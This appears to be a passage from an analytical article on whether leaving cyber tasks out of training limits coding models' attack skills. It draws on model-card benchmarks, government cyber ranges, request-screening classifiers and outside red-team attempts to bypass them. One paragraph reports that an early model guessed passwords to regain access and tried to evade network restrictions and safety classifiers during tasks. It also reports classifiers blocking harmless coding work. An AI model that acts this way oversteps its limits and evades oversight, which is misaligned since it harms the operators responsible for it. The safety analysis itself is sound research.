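| All explanations of vulnerabilities, including defensive ones | The recognition argument |
| Flawed functions, with every explanation kept | The imitation argument, and whether bad examples help recognition as they do for toxic text |
| Random documents and functions | Whether a smaller amount of data is enough to cause the changes |

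The random removal should match the largest of the other removals in size and in its mix of prose and code. All five models would need the same post-training. Programming examples written by another model can put security knowledge back, so the researchers would have to screen the post-training examples too, or at least report how many mention security.

Each model would then take five tests:

1. Write programs from ordinary requests that don't mention security. Functional tests and real attacks decide whether each program works and is secure.
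2. Write the same programs after a general reminder to follow security best practices.
3. Review pairs of functions from real projects, one flawed and one repaired, without knowing which is which.
4. Repair the flawed functions, again with attacks to check the result.
5. Attack programs with known vulnerabilities, to see whether the filter reduced the danger it was meant to reduce.

The third test needs both flaws that the filter's scanner can detect and flaws that it can't. It also needs a larger sample than usual. CWEval has only 119 tasks, so a single attempt at each could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points between two models. Several training runs per dataset would show how much results vary by chance, though few groups could pay for them.

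Only the fifth test needs a leading model, because models with seven billion parameters already write enough working programs on CWEval for researchers to compare the programs' security.

Researchers could run a cheaper version now by applying RMU to an open coding model, using the existing cyber text, and running the first four tests before and after. They would also need a copy that had unlearned an unrelated subject, such as economics, to show how much damage any unlearning does to programming. The second test would be particularly interesting because RMU disrupts the model's processing of text that looks like security material. The reminder might trigger that disruption, so a user who asked for secure code could get worse code than one who hadn't asked.

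## Released models that were not trained on cyber tasks

Nobody has run the five-model experiment, but Anthropic has released leading coding models that it says it did not deliberately train on cybersecurity tasks. It has also tested how well they attack software, so they are the closest thing to a field test of withholding. However, this covers only the withholding of rewarded practice on cyber tasks. Anthropic has not claimed to have removed insecure code, security tutorials or attack write-ups from the pretraining data.

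### What Anthropic left out

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the risks of its cyber abilities. Later that month, it released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone. In the announcement, Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning that it tried to lower the model's cyber skills without lowering its other skills. The announcement doesn't describe the method.

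The effort to limit Opus 4.7's cyber skill had a small effect, if any. Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym on the first try, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, also rates the two models' cyber ability as similar. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as notably better at difficult programming, so the effort may have prevented an accompanying rise in cyber skill, but a 0.7-point difference on one benchmark can't establish that.

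Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, states that the company "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks". Anthropic adds that any cyber skill the model has probably comes from general improvements. It made a similar statement about Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model.

These statements are about training tasks, not all the training data. Anthropic says it trained Opus 5 on public web data, private datasets and text from other models, and cleaned the data using methods "including deduplication and classification". Anthropic doesn't mention removing security material, so Opus 5 was presumably trained on thousands of explanations of SQL injection and plenty of exploit code. The word "deliberately" also doesn't rule out ordinary programming tasks that happen to involve security, as many bug fixes do.

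It is less clear whether Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, was trained on cyber tasks. The cyber section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports test results and safeguards, but not whether its training included such tasks.

### Tests of finding and exploiting flaws

Anthropic gave Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5 the same attack tests, with all safeguards switched off. The table below covers three of these tests:

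- **OSS-Fuzz** gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. At each one, the model has to find a flaw without hints and then work towards an exploit.
- **Firefox 147** gives the model a set of crashes that an earlier Claude model found in an old version of the browser. The model has to turn one of them into a working exploit, with some of the browser's usual protections absent.
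- **ExploitBench** gives the model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the official repair. The model has to build an exploit while V8's protections are on. There are 41 such flaws.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any finding | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top exploitation score | 0 | 4 | 13 |
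| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |

### More skill without cyber training

Opus 5 found flaws in twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets as Opus 4.8, wrote six times as many Firefox exploits, and wrote 99 ExploitBench exploits compared with Opus 4.8's two. If Anthropic trained neither model on cyber tasks, the improvement must have come from something else, most likely better general ability. If Opus 4.8 did have such training, the result is even more striking, because Opus 5 did far better without it.

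Anthropic may have kept trying to hold down cyber skill in Opus 4.8 and stopped for Opus 5, which would explain part of the rise. Comparing Opus 5 with Sonnet 5 helps because Anthropic says it did not target cyber skill in training either model. Sonnet 5 wrote no full exploits on ExploitBench. On CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated multi-stage attacks built by the security company Irregular, Sonnet 5 completed 3.3% of the challenges and Opus 5 completed 33.7%. Two models with the same stated policy on cyber training can therefore differ greatly in attack skill.

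That skill could plausibly come from general ability. To find a flaw in an unfamiliar project, a model has to read code, guess where it might fail, run it, and keep going after many wrong guesses. Coding agents do all of this when they fix ordinary bugs. Anthropic reports that the largest improvements from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 were in agentic coding, computer use and long office tasks.

Leaving cyber tasks out of training may have delayed exploit-writing ability only briefly. ExploitBench divides the work of building a full exploit into 16 steps. Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted in April, completed an average of 9.90 steps. Opus 5, which went on general release in July, completed 10.14. The two figures come from slightly different setups, but Opus 4.8 scored almost the same in both. Opus 5 was still behind on the Firefox test, with full exploits in 52.4% of trials, compared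 with 70.8% for Mythos Preview.

These results support the rediscovery objection for models that weren't trained on cyber tasks, but they don't test whether it holds when text about attacks is also withheld, because Opus 5's training data probably included a great deal of it.

### The gap between finding and exploiting

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are almost equally good at finding flaws in the OSS-Fuzz test, but Mythos 5 is clearly better at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this gap as deliberate, because it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, also attributes Opus 5's weaker exploitation partly to the lack of this training.

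This explanation makes sense because finding a flaw is close to debugging, which is part of every coding model's training. Turning the flaw into an exploit takes specialised skills that ordinary programming tasks seldom exercise, so a model trained without cyber tasks should fall behind at exploitation first. If that is right, a developer could leave out cyber tasks and get a model that helps maintainers find flaws but is less useful to attackers.

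The comparison doesn't establish this, though. Anthropic doesn't state in the Opus 5 card what cyber training Mythos 5 received, or whether it included the exercises that Opus 5 lacked, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the table compares a trained model with an untrained one.

The two models also differ in other ways. Mythos 5 belongs to a more capable class, and thezvi notes that Opus 5 costs half as much as Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. A larger or more expensively trained model might be better at exploits even without training on cyber exercises. However, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matches or beats Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many general tests. A difference in overall ability alone would probably appear more evenly across tests, and this is the best reason to think that something specific to cyber training is involved.

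The near-tie in finding flaws may itself be misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, adds another model to the series, and the Opus 4.8 card supplies the figures for Mythos Preview:

| OSS-Fuzz result | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets with any finding | 76.7% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Targets with the top exploitation score | 12 | 4 | 13 | 17 |

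All four models found flaws in 77% to 80% of the targets. Mythos 5.1 is the strongest at exploitation, with 245 full exploits in the 250 Firefox trials and 222 in the 410 ExploitBench runs, but it found flaws in slightly fewer targets than Mythos 5. The remaining fifth of the targets may be so hard that the test can't distinguish good models from better ones, in which case Mythos 5 could still be much better than Opus 5 at finding difficult flaws.

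Anthropic also cites the Firefox test as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87.2% of trials and Mythos 5 in 90.0%. But the test supplies the crashes, so partial progress means reaching an early stage of exploitation, not finding a vulnerability. On that reading, the two models are close in the early stages of exploitation but far apart in completing an exploit.

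The size of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 depends on the test. Opus 5 wrote 59% as many Firefox exploits as Mythos 5 and 75% as many exploits on ExploitBench. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit 869 known vulnerabilities in a range of programs, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as approaching Mythos 5 when both had two hours per task. Even if the lack of training on cyber tasks explains the entire gap, Opus 5 can still write exploits for modern browser components, which could help a criminal.

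### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found no clear gap at all. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over step by step. Anthropic reprints its findings in the Opus 5 card:

| Range | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a company network | Completed in 8 of 10 attempts | Comparable | Comparable |
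| Doing Life, a similar network with basic defences | Best attempt reached step 22 of 23 | Best attempt reached step 21 | Best attempt reached step 21 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Not completed | Not completed | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

AISI concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to both Mythos models. It judged that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has a way in. On Doing Life, Opus 5's best attempt got further than the best attempt by either Mythos model, but Opus 5 completed fewer steps on average than they did. On Cooling Tower, it averaged more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview.

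The gap may disappear because AISI builds its ranges around weaknesses that are common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An intruder there has to link many known weaknesses together and keep track of a long plan, which is different from inventing a new browser exploit. Opus 5 is strong at long tasks in general, so a lack of exploit practice may not hinder it much on a badly maintained network, which many real victims have.

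CyScenarioBench, which also tests long, multi-stage attacks, complicates that explanation. Mythos 5 completed 47.0% of the challenges, compared with 33.7% for Opus 5. The benchmark's simulated networks include monitoring that responds to the intruder, while AISI's ranges record detections without acting on them. Opus 5 might fall further behind when a network responds to its attacks. Neither comparison is precise, because Anthropic used only nine of the benchmark's challenges and AISI's headline result is based on ten attempts.

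According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete an AISI test attack on a company network from start to finish. AISI thinks attack skill increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, which agrees with Anthropic's account of Opus 5. But the article doesn't establish what cyber training OpenAI gave GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence on this point than Opus 5.

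ShayBenMoshe also hoped that a model ignorant of hacking would find it harder to escape its developer's control. Opus 5 did know about hacking, but its behaviour shows that some rule-breaking takes little expertise. During internal use, an early version that had lost access to a service tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. In other cases, Opus 5 tried to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers to finish a user's task. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, about the same rate as for Mythos 5, so leaving out cyber exercises seems to have made no difference to how often it happened.

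### Screening requests

Anthropic doesn't rely on the missing training to make Opus 5 safe to release. Its main protection against attackers is a set of classifiers that screen what people ask the model to do. They work in two stages:

1. A probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything that looks like a cyber attack. Probes are cheap enough to run on all traffic.
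2. A separate language model examines the flagged conversations. Its verdict, combined with the probe's, decides whether to block the exchange.

Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and then on automatically generated attacks against the classifiers. It gave extra weight to long agent sessions because they allow large-scale abuse.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 with and without such safeguards, which allows a direct comparison with its attempt to reduce skill in training:

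| Test | Opus 4.7, off | Opus 4.7, on | Opus 4.8, off | Opus 4.8, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 7.1% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Firefox 147: at least partial progress | 35.2% | 0% | 68.8% | 0% |

After the training experiment, Opus 4.7 scored within a point of its predecessor on CyberGym, whereas the classifiers cut its score by 66 points. Even with the safeguards on, Opus 4.8 still reached the second of five exploitation grades on 4.9% of OSS-Fuzz targets, down from 18.1% without them.

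A classifier can also draw distinctions that a data filter can't, because it runs on each request. It can allow a maintainer to repair a heap overflow and block someone who asks for an exploit, whereas removing material about heap overflows from the training data affects every user. Anthropic sorts requests into three groups. It blocks those that are almost always harmful, such as writing a computer worm, and those with some honest uses but a high potential for harm, such as developing exploits. In Opus 4.8 it allowed the third group, which includes looking for vulnerabilities, by default. Security professionals can apply to have some of the blocks removed.

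Fable 5's stricter rules blocked searches for vulnerabilities. With Opus 5, Anthropic again allowed these searches for all users if the model has the source code. Anthropic's reason is that finding bugs is a normal part of writing secure software, so a block would lead customers to publish more flawed code. The objection under ShayBenMoshe's post is similar, but it concerns training data instead of screening. Anthropic still blocks searches in compiled programs because people who have only the compiled version are more often attackers.

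Having a program's source code is an imperfect sign of good intentions. An attacker usually doesn't have the code of a private web shop, but anyone can download the code of an open-source project, including the 228 projects in OSS-Fuzz. An attacker can use Opus 5 to look for flaws in these projects and then write the exploit without its help. Anthropic accepts this because it thinks allowing such searches helps defenders more than attackers.

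Outside testers have tried to break the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on Opus 5 and completed one of the forbidden tasks, using prompts tailored to that task. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan failed after 150 attempts per task. Anthropic had earlier said that breaking Fable 5's safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. However, the testers worked on a fixed set of examples, and a determined criminal could spend more than 100 hours.

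Screening has a larger weakness, which testing cannot fix: it protects a model only while the developer runs it. If someone stole the weights of Opus 5, they could run the model without classifiers, and it would have all the attack skill in the first table. The effect of a pretraining filter, at least in the biology experiments, remains in the model no matter who runs it. This difference matters only in the event of theft if a developer keeps its weights private, but screening cannot protect a model whose weights are published.

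When classifiers flag a request to Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, most of Anthropic's products pass it to the less skilled Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. A developer could extend this idea by training a single fallback model on filtered data and using it only for the small share of conversations that look suspicious.

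### The card's "secure coding" figures

For the part of the Opus 5 card headed "Secure and defensive coding", Anthropic sampled security-related conversations from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many the new classifiers would block. Opus 5's classifiers blocked far fewer than Fable 5's. Despite the heading, this test does not measure the second meaning of "safer".

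That is useful to programmers, because a model that refuses to patch a known vulnerability leaves it in place. In Wu and colleagues' study, safety checks blocked some of Fable 5's attempts at ordinary programming tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers still block some harmless work and are more likely to do so than Opus 5's.

But a model's classifiers could let every defensive request through, and the model could still answer all of them with vulnerable code. None of the tests in the card's cyber section measures what share of the programs Opus 5 writes contain a flaw, so they can't show whether leaving out cyber tasks made its code more secure, less secure, or neither.

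Opus 5 found vulnerabilities in four-fifths of OSS-Fuzz targets without clues, so it did not need cyber exercises to recognise them. This form of withholding therefore seems to leave recognition intact. These scores address only part of the question, because a model can recognise a flaw and still write it when the request doesn't mention security, as the review tests of older models showed.

Anthropic could help test whether training on cyber exercises affects the code a model writes by running Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on the tasks that Wu and colleagues used. It would also have to disclose how the two models' training differed before anyone could attribute a difference in their code to those exercises.

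### Models after Opus 5

It is unclear whether Anthropic has kept cyber tasks out of the training data for its newer models. It released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026 and Haiku 5.5 in October. The summaries that Anthropic (2026) publishes on its Transparency Hub describe the training data of all three in general terms and again list "deduplication and classification" as the cleaning methods. The descriptions don't mention cyber tasks.

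The summaries do show that Anthropic continues to train its models to refuse. In one test, Claude models working as coding agents received 61 cyber-related requests that break Anthropic's rules, such as requests for malware, ten times each. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0% of them, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3%, and Sonnet 5.5 refused 85.2%. Without the extra classifiers, the models therefore failed to refuse about 15% to 19% of the harmful requests. Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of a matching set of sensitive but permitted requests, so it distinguished prohibited requests from permitted ones fairly well.

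The safeguards on source code have outlasted the public statements about training. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1, like Opus 5, to look for vulnerabilities in source code at every level of access, even though Fable 5.1's underlying model was the strongest at cyber tasks that Anthropic had released by then. No other leading developer appears to have said that it kept cyber tasks out of a model's training, and none has published a comparison that shows what this achieves.
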